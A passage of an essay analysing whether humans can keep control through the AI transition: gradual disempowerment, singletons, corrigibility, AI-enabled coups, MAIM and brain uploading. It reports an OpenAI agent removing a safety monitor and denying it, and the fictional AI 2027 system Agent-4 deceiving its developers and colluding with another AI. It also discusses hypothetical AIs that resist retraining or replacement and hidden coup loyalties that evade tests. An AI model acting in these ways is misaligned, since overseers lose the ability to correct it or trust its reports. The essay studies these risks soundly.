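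*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) offers the "Flash Crash" of May 2010 as a precedent. One large sell order and a wave of selling by high-speed trading algorithms wiped almost $1 trillion off American share values. Firms had automated their trading over years and the failure took only minutes, so the case shows how gradual dependence can end in a sudden breakdown, although prices rebounded within half an hour.

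### What job and income figures can show

According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, labour's share of American output has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. A large and lasting fall in labour's share would suggest that AI differs from those machines.

Even a fall in the labour share would not prove that people were losing control to AI, because other things can lower it, such as greater market power for large companies. The share also measures who receives income, not who makes decisions. Nearly all the income that doesn't go to employees goes to people who own businesses, shares and land. A fall would therefore fit Davidson's prediction of concentrated wealth at least as well as a transfer of power to AI.

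Healthy job and wage figures wouldn't be strong evidence against the argument. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate it with a simple model in which wages rise at first, as AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. Because good early figures would also fit the argument, it is hard to refute, and its supporters need to name other signs that would count against it.

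*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes several ways to measure whether people are losing control. Researchers could track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money those systems spend without supervision, how complex legislation becomes and whether democratic votes still change policy. If AI did far more of the work while these measures stayed steady, the paper's argument that people could gradually lose control would be much weaker.

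### Jedlička's case for conflict

In a critique of both accounts published in August 2026, Jedlička argues that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh count only feedback that worsens the danger and ignore feedback that would slow it. He considers them technological determinists, who treat society as passively shaped by technology. He thinks their scenarios are unlikely to unfold as described, because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back.

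Public beliefs about AI can matter more than its actual effects. If people blame AI for layoffs that bad management caused, AI companies will still face the anger. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička sees early parallels in today's hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, and the Hollywood writers' 2023 campaign for rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Jedlička imagines politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on AI, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or autonomy to it.

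Jedlička cites a study in which children formed strong bonds with robots within days. Such attachments could lead the public to defend AI, but people who feel that a technology restricts their freedom often resist it to get that freedom back. Countries would also diverge, because the European Union has stricter AI laws and more social protection than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over both companies and public debate. Jedlička therefore expects the transition to branch into many paths rather than follow the same course worldwide.

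The most dramatic branch is a social singularity, set off by people's expectation of a technological one. To qualify, the reaction has to redirect how companies develop AI or how governments regulate it; protests or a delay in regulation wouldn't be enough. A social singularity could come years before any technical threshold and might prevent that threshold from ever being reached, which would make the forecast of a technological singularity self-defeating. It could also fail, and the technological singularity would follow anyway. Jedlička gives no probabilities for these outcomes.

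His charge is only partly fair. Kasirzadeh's account allows for temporary recoveries, and she describes citizens who resist surveillance, though governments respond by increasing it. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies and states would use their growing power to undermine the attempt. Both accounts include resistance, but neither examines the conditions under which it might succeed, which is a serious gap.

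Neither Kulveit nor Kasirzadeh appears to have replied to the critique, but some earlier remarks answer part of it. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, rejects "complete technological determinism" because it denies human agency. He describes a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who are trying to make human labour worthless. According to Wilbin's summary of an August 2025 interview, Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud expects activism to be the only means of influence left to people without an economic role. Duvenaud also warns that democracies with millions of full-time activists might be at a disadvantage against governments that restrict civil liberties.

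### Would resistance keep people in control?

Jedlička's historical examples come from societies that needed the protesters. The Luddites didn't stop the power loom, but British workers later won votes, schools and legal protection, partly because factories and armies needed them. If AI removed that need, a failed revolt might not lead to later concessions.

People therefore have the most leverage before the harm is obvious. In the invented state, the same tax protest costs the government 48% of its revenue at the start and 3% twenty years later. This weakens another of Davidson's arguments, that society can deal with gradual problems as they appear, when it will understand them better and have powerful AI to help. He is right that society will understand the problems better, but people also need some way to make governments and companies act on that understanding.

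A late revolt might fail even if people used force. Kulveit and colleagues think a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect. Jedlička concedes that a suppressed uprising may strengthen the existing order for decades or permanently. He also accepts that people could lose control for good even if they lived peacefully alongside AI.

Resistance is more likely to succeed if it comes early. Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI in 2023 by striking while the studios still needed them. A national movement would face a harder problem because, as Christiano warned, a country that restricted AI on its own might fall behind its rivals.

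Much also depends on what a successful movement asks for. Giving the government control of AI companies' profits would make people safer from the companies but more dependent on the government. To reduce that dependence, Davidson suggests that the state use taxes on AI to give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't need renewing in every budget, though they would still rely on the state to protect their property.

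## Could one government, company or AI system direct the transition?

A single government, company or AI system could direct the transition if it got far enough ahead of its rivals and its AI reliably worked as intended. It could then end the race between developers and hold everyone to the same safety rules. But people would have little chance to correct its mistakes or remove it from power, because advanced AI could do the work of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation every ruler now needs.

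### Bostrom's singleton

Direct control, taken to its limit, produces a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) described a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. His examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, and even a single moral code that people everywhere follow and enforce.

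A singleton does not have to control everyone's life. It could contain many groups with different goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might do so little beyond keeping the peace that people would hardly notice it.

A singleton is attractive because it can solve problems that independent states cannot. It could make all the countries in an arms race slow down together, when none would dare to alone, and stop AI companies from gaining an advantage by skipping safety tests. Bostrom adds that a singleton created in advance might share the benefits of a new technology more fairly than a group that seized power by winning the race.

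The main danger is a bad singleton. When one country is badly governed, people can leave, other countries can overtake it or intervene, and its citizens can see that life is better elsewhere. None of this is possible if one government rules everywhere. Suppose ten independent countries each have a 20% chance of becoming a tyranny, while a carefully designed singleton has a 5% chance. The average person is a quarter as likely to live under tyranny with the singleton, but the chance of tyranny everywhere rises from about one in ten million to one in 20. Real countries influence and conquer one another, so one in ten million is too low, but the trade-off remains.

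Bostrom thinks surveillance and mind-control technology might let a singleton suppress internal challenges for ever. A permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe by his definition, even if it killed nobody. He still thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, because people have organised into ever larger units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to states and international institutions. That trend is weak evidence about AI. The League of Nations and the United Nations, which he calls the most ambitious attempts so far, each took a world war to bring about, and neither came close to having a singleton's powers.

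### Obedience or built-in values

The AI at the centre of such a plan could be designed to be obedient or value-guided. An obedient AI does what a chosen authority tells it, while a value-guided AI acts on aims its designers built in at the start, regardless of who gives it orders.

Suppose a president loses an election, refuses to leave, and orders the AI that runs the country's electricity grid to cut off the cities where people are protesting. An obedient AI would cut the power, but a value-guided AI would refuse, and the president would have to give way.

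Suppose the designers gave that second AI slightly too much concern for preventing accidents. It begins to ration electricity to factories, sports grounds and other places where people get hurt. The new, fairly elected government orders engineers to retrain it. By the AI's own values, retraining would cause thousands of injuries, so it has the same kind of reason to resist the new president as it had to refuse the old one. People would want it to refuse the old president but accept retraining under the new one, and it can tell the two cases apart only if its values are already right.

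Some developers want a compromise in which an AI may decline an order but never resists when people shut it down or retrain it. Researchers call an AI that accepts correction in this way corrigible. In the example, the defeated president would have to get the AI retrained before it would cut the power. Retraining takes time and needs engineers, who might refuse or go to court. The protection is worth having, but it depends on those engineers and disappears if another AI can do the retraining.

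### Acting on what people would want

Designers who choose built-in values have to decide whose values to use. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the AI work out what people would want if they understood their situation better. In a simple case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing the diamond is in box B. An AI that served Fred's extrapolated volition would give him box B.

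LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes an AI that predicts what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up together for longer. The AI does this for humanity as a whole and derives its goals from the wishes that converge. The programmers would not have to make their own morality permanent, and no country would get to impose its values on the rest.

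LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes two familiar problems with the proposal: nobody knows how to build such a system, and people's values might not converge however much they learned. The result might also depend on details of the method, such as which facts the AI assumes people learn first. The designers would choose those details, so they would keep much of the influence the plan was meant to take from them. Yudkowsky considered his essay obsolete almost as soon as he published it, because it confused a starting procedure for an AI with a description of a nice place to live.

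Another objection is that predicting what people would choose, even perfectly, does not give them the autonomy to choose for themselves. If living people objected to the AI's plans, it could answer that wiser versions of them would agree, and they would have no way to check this claim.

OpenAI now rejects this kind of substitution, at least for individual users. Its Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the October 2026 version that lets the model help users think about what they might later regret, but says it should not treat its forecast of their eventual choice as "a decision the user has already made".

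### Goertzel's AI Nanny

A more modest plan is to build a guardian that gives humanity more time without deciding its final values. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2012) starts from a suggestion by Chalmers that if no singularity happens within a few centuries, the most likely reason is that people or human-level AI systems decided against one. Goertzel describes one way this could happen. People would build an "AI Nanny" with mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers. It would prevent a singularity permanently, or delay one until people understood how to bring it about safely.

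According to the Alignment Forum, the Nanny would be connected to a worldwide surveillance network and would control humanity's robots. GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI* also requires the Nanny to reconsider its goals when people ask it to, block any technology that would hinder its work, and hand over control to another AI at a set time.

These requirements conflict. The Nanny might treat a campaign to retrain it, or an early version of the AI due to replace it, as a technology that hinders its work. Whether it stepped aside would depend on how it interpreted its instructions, and by then nobody would have the power to overrule it. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued, as GreaterWrong reports, that building a safe Nanny would require solving most of the problems of building a safe superintelligence. If so, the Nanny would be least useful for its main purpose, protecting people until they solve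 those problems.

A mildly superhuman system with a narrow task might be easier to test than one that keeps getting smarter. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) calls such a system an AI Nanny and thinks it might well be the best path to a singularity that follows human values. He accepts that building one would be risky, but considers it better than letting dangerous technology develop without one.

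### Microsoft and OpenAI favour obedience

The two companies' rules for today's models are the nearest thing to a working version of direct control, although neither company proposes to rule the world. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, says he aims to build AI that is subordinate to people, has limited autonomy and mostly works in a single field. His main example is medicine, where a Microsoft system solved 85% of a set of very difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with about 20% for doctors.

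*Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Microsoft will accept less capable AI in return for more control. The company followed this in September 2026 with a draft code of conduct, under which its AI must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways people can understand, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). Microsoft will count a task as a failure if the AI breaks the code to complete it.

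Suleyman writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are, and that they would have to keep containing it "in perpetuity". He proposes not building such a system. But he also promises everyone an AI companion that helps them learn, act and get things done, which sounds much more general than a medical specialist. He also admits that less careful developers may move faster, so Microsoft's restraint would not by itself prevent one of them from building a less controllable system first.

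OpenAI's chain of command is more explicit. The company writes the Model Spec and sets the limits, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains. Developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. The October version makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company's models also need to understand human values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Mowshowitz reports that the model must support attempts to correct it or shut it down and should flag any sign that someone has compromised its oversight.

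*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that OpenAI aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. It prefers obedience because, if the models decided which instructions to obey by judging what was good for society, OpenAI would in effect be ruling on morality for everyone who used them. In the same document, the company opposes AI whose control is "concentrated in the hands of a few". Yet OpenAI alone can change the top-level rules. Because it publishes them, outsiders can notice and criticise a change, but they cannot block it.

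### What has to go right

Both designs depend on the method of control working the first time. A system that can defeat every threat to its supremacy can also defeat an attempt to repair it, so a fault discovered later may be permanent. Under step-by-step supervision, by contrast, people hope to learn from small failures.

Current methods of directing AI systems are not very reliable. OpenAI tested its models against the version of its Model Spec that predates the October revision and found that GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The tests also cover matters such as tone, so most of GPT-5.4 Thinking's failures may be harmless. More worryingly, OpenAI disclosed in October that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

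The leader also has to stay ahead. If its rivals are three months behind, it has at most three months to check its system before it must either take risks or lose its lead. A rival that steals the trained model can catch up immediately.

Finally, whoever holds the power must be trustworthy, and other people must be able to replace them. An AI could take orders from an office instead of a particular person, so that a new president would automatically gain control of it. But someone would have to tell the AI who the president was, and after a disputed election people would disagree about that.

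If all this holds, the case for direct control is strong. One authority could stop reckless projects everywhere, take as long as it needed to work on safety, and prevent a race in which every developer is afraid to slow down. That could greatly reduce the risk of extinction. The case is much weaker on human autonomy, because most people would be free only for as long as the authority chose to respect their freedom.

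### How AI could replace a ruler's supporters

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine what happens when the authority is not trustworthy. They think the likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and that such a coup could succeed even in an established democracy. Their central point is that even dictators now rely on other people. AI could remove that dependence in stages:

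1. A ruler gives orders, but soldiers, police officers and civil servants have to carry them out.
2. Those people can refuse, stall, resign or warn the public, so the ruler must keep enough of them loyal or afraid.
3. AI becomes able to do their jobs. It might take over planning, surveillance and cyberattacks early on, and fighting and policing once there are enough capable drones and robots.
4. The government replaces people with AI, often for ordinary reasons such as cost and speed.
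5. Someone with access to the AI's instructions or training makes it loyal to one person instead of to the law.
6. People still object, but they no longer hold the jobs that would let them stop anything.

The second stage has determined whether real coups succeeded. In August 1991, hardliners who controlled the Soviet army and the KGB tried to seize power in Moscow. Members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

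Replacing people who could refuse an order with copies of one AI model weakens the check on a plotter more than the number of people replaced suggests. If a plot needs ten human commanders and each has an independent 80% chance of going along with it, the chance that all ten do so is about 11%. Ten copies of one AI model in those posts will nearly always respond alike, so a plotter who can win over one can nearly always win over all ten. The plotter can also test the order on a private copy, whereas sounding out a general might expose the plot. Human commanders watch what the others do, so their choices are not fully independent, but they are far more independent than those of copies of one program.

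Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make a coup easier. An institution's leaders could openly build an AI workforce loyal only to them. Someone could train an AI to have a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect, and that AI might pass the loyalty on to successors it helped to build. A few people could also have exclusive access to the most capable systems, which is especially likely after an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

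Alignment in the narrow sense would not prevent any of this, since an AI that faithfully served someone plotting a coup would help carry it out. Developers could instead train models to refuse to help with a coup, give several independent groups access to the best systems, and let outside auditors search for hidden loyalties. Training a model to refuse builds in a value, which brings back some of the risks of value-guided AI. These risks seem manageable if the AI only declines to act and never resists correction.

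A comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting a coup with AI would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because the plotter would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to keep it in check. That danger might deter a careful plotter, but an overconfident one could hand control to the AI by accident, which would be worse for everyone.

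The likelihood of such a coup remains very uncertain. Governments still need many people, and defenders could use AI to uncover plots. But each time a government automates a post, it removes somebody who might have refused an order, so the best time to add other safeguards is before most of those people are replaced.

### Would rivals let one state win?

Rival governments might try to stop a state from reaching superintelligence first. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that a state close to superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, because it could dominate them if it kept control of its AI and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Its rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project.

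Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In this standoff, states spy on one another's AI projects. If one state makes a bid for dominance, a rival secretly corrupts its training runs. If that fails, the rival can attack the data centre's power or cooling systems through the internet, and as a last resort it can bomb the building. No state makes the bid because all of them know this. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that governments explain in advance how they would escalate and that companies build data centres far from cities. They also warn that a secretive American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would provoke the attacks it was meant to avoid.

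MAIM would prevent any one country from directly controlling the transition and give each of the strongest powers a veto. The veto works only if each power can see what the others are doing. Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a rival could miss a breakthrough in algorithms, which has no obvious outward signs, or attack an ordinary project after mistaking it for a bid for dominance. METR's experience supports his objection, since its staff could not measure the pace of progress precisely even from inside Anthropic, and foreign spies would usually know much less.

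David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that recursive self-improvement might move too fast for rivals to detect it and respond. They would then have to set their threshold for attacking at an earlier stage, when the danger was less obvious and an attack was harder to justify.

The nuclear comparison is also misleading about timing. A nuclear power threatens to strike back after an attack, so each side does best by waiting. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, which rewards acting early on uncertain evidence. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has always had to cope with uncertainty. They have a point, since quietly ruining a training run does far less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch. But the victim can usually start the run again, so sabotage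 only delays it, and a state that wanted lasting safety would have to keep attacking or negotiate.

### Two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues (2025), combines these problems. OpenBrain, an invented American company, uses AI to speed up its own research, and China steals one of its models. By late 2027, the company's researchers have evidence that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using it while China is only months behind.

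In the "race" ending, the committee carries on after some quick fixes. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, and the successor earns the trust of politicians and generals by giving them excellent advice. It later reaches an agreement with its Chinese counterpart that serves the two AI systems rather than their governments. People appear to be in charge until shortly before the AI kills them in 2030.

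In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, calls in outside experts and confirms that it has been deceiving them. They shut it down and build safer systems whose reasoning people can read. The resulting superintelligence does what the committee wants, and humanity survives and prospers.

Whether the slowdown ending turns out well depends on luck. The safer systems have to work while China is still behind, and the few committee members who control them have to use their power well, which nobody outside the committee could make them do. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not recommend this ending as a plan and say that it relies on optimistic technical assumptions. An ambitious member who gained sole control of the same obedient superintelligence could use it to establish a permanent dictatorship.

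## Would enhancing people or uploading minds keep humans in control?

Enhancement or uploading would probably not keep humans in control by itself. Brain implants barely speed up thinking, genetically enhanced children would need decades to grow up, and the best attempts to copy a brain have only reached the fruit fly. All of these routes also depend on the assumption that a person whom technology extends or copies still makes the decisions and is still human in the sense that matters. This is easy to accept for a patient who moves a cursor with an implant, but much harder for a copied mind running on somebody else's computer.

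### Brain-computer interfaces and the merger with AI

A brain-computer interface turns brain activity into commands for a machine. Electrodes pick up signals from neurons, software works out which movement or word the user intends, and a computer carries out the command. Some interfaces also send signals to the brain by stimulating neurons.

Musk has said that the long-term purpose of his company Neuralink is to give people a link fast enough to become "symbiotic with AI", because fingers are too slow. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil expects tiny robots to enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect its outer layer, the neocortex, to artificial neurons in the cloud. He expects this to expand human intelligence a millionfold by 2045. In his view, people would have no separate machine to supervise, because the AI would be part of them.

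Today's implants are medical devices for people with paralysis. Vance's *The Merge* profiles Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, who uses it to move a cursor. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that American regulators allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial in November 2026, after work with more than 30 participants. The device is still investigational, whereas China approved an implant called NEO in March 2026. According to *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026), a patient in Shanghai received the first commercial NEO implant on July 13, ten years after a car accident impaired the use of his hands.

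These brain implants are slower than a healthy body. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, cite one that decodes imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute and another that decodes attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, compared with 120 words a minute for a skilled typist.

### Ten bits per second

Faster implants would soon run into a limit in the user. Zheng and Meister measure how much information people's choices contain, in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The typist produces two words a second, at about five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the rate is

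2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second.

Tasks that hardly involve the fingers give similar results. A champion who solves Rubik's cubes blindfolded takes in one of about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. Measured rates range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. Ten is therefore a rough average, far below the 1.6 billion bits per second that the colour-sensing cells of one eye can transmit. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through his implant at about 10 bits per second and that a telephone would serve him just as well.

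*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object to this figure because the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which carries far more information. They may well be right about the nervous system as a whole, but supervising an AI is deliberate thought.

More electrodes would not remove the limit either. Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that an implant may detect a word the user is reading silently, considering or trying to suppress. The word counts as something the user has said only when the user selects and confirms it. Jiang expects real gains from software that saves time by predicting what the user wants. But the more the software fills in, the less of the result the user has chosen.

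The limit matters most if the machine component is much faster than the person. A mind running a million times faster than a human one lives a subjective year in about 31.6 seconds. In that time, a person at 10 bits per second can convey 316 bits, or about 63 words. If the person gives only yes-or-no answers, the fast mind receives at most one every 28 hours of its own time.

| Speed of the machine component | Real time per subjective year | Words a person can convey in that time, without a break | Subjective time that passes while a person thinks for ten minutes |
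|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times human | 36.5 days | 6.3 million | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 times human | 8.8 hours | 63,000 | 7 days |
| 1,000,000 times human | 32 seconds | 63 | 19 years |

An interface that raised the person's rate a hundredfold would still allow only 6,300 words per subjective year in the last row. Reading would also be too slow. Even at 50 bits per second, the top of the measured range, the person could read only about 300 words about each subjective year of the machine's work, and the machine would have to write that summary.

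People can still direct something complicated with very few bits, and one bit is enough to stop a project. Jiang gives the example of a practised cube solver, who decides to turn one face and leaves the details to trained muscles, reflexes and the sense of touch. But muscles have no aims of their own. A person could direct a fast AI component in the same way only if it waited for answers, reported honestly and understood brief instructions as the person meant them. Developers would have to solve alignment to build such a component, so merging with AI does not avoid the problem.

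Kurzweil could answer that the fast component *is* the person. But if intelligence grew a millionfold, the original brain would do about a millionth of the thinking. The person would remain in charge only if the fast component had taken on their values, and the company that built it would have strongly influenced whether it did.

### Biological enhancement

Biological enhancement changes the brain itself, through drugs, gene editing or embryo selection. Embryo selection is closest to practical use. A clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation and reads DNA from a few cells of each. It then scores each embryo based on many genetic variants researchers have linked to intelligence, and the parents choose which one to implant. American companies such as Nucleus Genomics and Herasight were already selling these scores in 2025.

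Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much embryo selection could raise IQ in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They assumed that the genetic differences between one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of about 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of 11.5 points. The best of a hundred is on average 2.51 above it, a gain of 18.8 points, so choosing from ten times as many embryos increases the gain by less than two-thirds.

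These figures hold only if the genetic score is perfect. If the score correlated at only 0.3 with the embryos' true genetic differences, the gain from choosing among ten embryos would fall to about 3.5 points. Gene editing is no easier, because thousands of variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them only slightly.

The slowest step in embryo selection is waiting for the children to grow up. If parents choose an embryo in December 2026, the child will turn 25 in 2052, seven years after Kurzweil's date for the singularity. Shulman and Bostrom also considered making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells, which could fit several generations of selection into a few years in the laboratory. The resulting children would still need at least two decades before they could help with AI research.

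This route raises the fewest doubts of the three about whether the enhanced person is still human, because a child with a slightly better set of ordinary human genes is an ordinary human being. But gains of 10 or 20 IQ points would not change the speeds in the table above.

### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would remove the speed limit by moving the person onto faster hardware. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe three stages:

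1. Researchers record the activity of neurons in a living brain.
2. After death, they preserve the brain, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron through the slices, and people correct its errors. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.
3. Programmers build a model from the map, adjust it until it reproduces the recorded activity, and connect it to a real or virtual body.

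An emulation reproduces the processes inside the brain that cause behaviour, while a simulation reproduces only the behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would recall the event or find that it had no such memory.

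| Animal | Map of connections | Neurons recorded at once | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About ten complete maps | About half | Reproduce basic behaviours |
| Fruit fly | Complete | Tens of thousands | Predict some feeding and grooming responses |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain | Reproduce particular circuits |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | About 1 million, or 1% of the brain | Proof of concept |
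| Human | One cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain | Very small areas, in patients | Feasibility tests |

The fly map has improved since Zanichelli and colleagues compiled these results. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. It contains more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many.

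The cost of mapping a brain fell from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and the images would fill more than two billion one-terabyte drives. Forrest Collman, who worked on the mouse map, told The New York Times (2025) that the human brain seemed "outside the range of what is possible" for now.

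Money alone would not solve the recording problem. Researchers can take years to map a dead brain, but they have to record neural activity in a living one as it happens, and nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. For a human brain, they would have to infer how each neuron behaves from its shape, connections and chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues call that an unsolved challenge and suggest starting with worms, flies and fish.

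### A fly that walks

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly and released a video of it walking to food, grooming and eating. The company's more modest technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), explains that the team joined an existing model of about 140,000 neurons to an existing virtual body. A few neurons sent high-level signals such as "turn" or "groom", and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The team chose the links between brain and body partly by hand. Learning, hunger and other internal states were largely missing.

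Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) then showed in *The digital sphinx* that a lifelike walk proves little. They connected a model of a roundworm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The result walked very much like a fly, although roundworms have no legs. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that his team's fly was not "a full blown copy".

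The September map led to a wave of videos in which virtual flies played computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that in most of the videos he could check, the brain model did not link the senses to movement as a real fly's brain does. A connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons but leaves out, among other things, how strong and how fast each connection is.

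Voters, courts and colleagues would judge an uploaded person mostly by behaviour, so a simulation trained on a politician's speeches and letters might convince all of them that it was the politician while making decisions the politician would have rejected.

### Copied workers in *The Age of Em*

A perfect emulation could still have very little freedom. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) works out the economics of a world in which emulated people, or "ems", are the first cheap human-level AI. In that world, an employer trains one em for a job and then copies it a million times.

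Human wages can stay well above the cost of living partly because a new worker takes about twenty years to raise. An em can be copied as quickly as a file. If an em costs $1 an hour to run and employers pay $10, anyone with the right to copy a suitable em can profit by running another. They will keep adding copies until the wage falls to little more than $1, because an em that asks for $2 will lose the job to a copy that accepts $1.10.

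The summary in *The Age of Em* describes a world where most ems work nearly all the time for close to subsistence wages, and most are temporary copies deleted after a short task. Hanson told MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, that ems would typically run at 1,000 times human speed and that most would be copies of the best few hundred people. Biological humans would all have to retire. They would be rich as a group, but only because they owned property in an economy that no longer needed their work, which would carry risks.

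Hanson does not assume that ems are slaves. He told Gizmodo that supply and demand determine wages but not who owns whom, and that slavery offers little profit when wages are already near subsistence. This is some reassurance about employers who care only about profit, but not about a ruler or company that wants obedience for its own sake. Even a legally free em must keep working to pay for the computer it runs on.

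The economist Bryan Caplan raised a different problem on Econlib (2016). He argued that if employers copy only a tiny, hand-picked group, they will choose "humble workaholics" who serve without complaint. Caplan was objecting to Hanson's method of predicting how ems will behave from how ordinary people behave, but his point is also a serious objection to uploading as a way to preserve human autonomy. Employers could fill the world with people who seldom want to decide anything just by choosing whom to copy, without altering any minds.

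A government could set a minimum wage for ems, but Hanson thinks this would put the country's economy at a disadvantage and that businesses would evade the law by running hidden copies. Enforcing the law would require inspecting computers everywhere, which would take powers close to those of a singleton.

All this depends on emulation arriving before other AI that can do the same jobs. As of December 2026 that looks very unlikely, because AI agents can do days of skilled work while researchers are still arguing about emulating fly brains. Hanson's argument about wages still holds, since it applies to any worker that companies can copy cheaply, but those workers would probably not be copied from humans.

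### Bostrom's case for enhancement

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that enhancement could prepare people for superintelligent AI even if enhanced people couldn't keep pace with it. Developers can make AI more capable through trial and error and faster hardware. Making a superintelligence safe depends more on foresight, because they may be unable to recover from the first serious mistake. Making researchers more intelligent should therefore speed up safety work more than it speeds up AI development.

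The argument fits what is known about safety research, where good judgment is scarce and experienced people often disagree about which proposals are worth pursuing. Its weakness is that enhancement helps only if it comes early enough, and AI is improving in months while embryo selection takes decades. Faster AI might bring emulation closer, since AI already does most of the tracing in brain maps. But an AI that could quickly solve the remaining problems of neuroscience might be the system people had hoped to prepare for.

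Emulation has a further difficulty, which Bostrom himself raised. It would not replace the transition to superintelligent AI but add another transition before it. In an invented example, the AI transition has a 20% chance of catastrophe if it comes first. If emulation comes first, it carries a 10% risk of its own but prepares people well enough to cut the later risk to 15%. The total is

1 − (0.90 × 0.85) = 23.5%,

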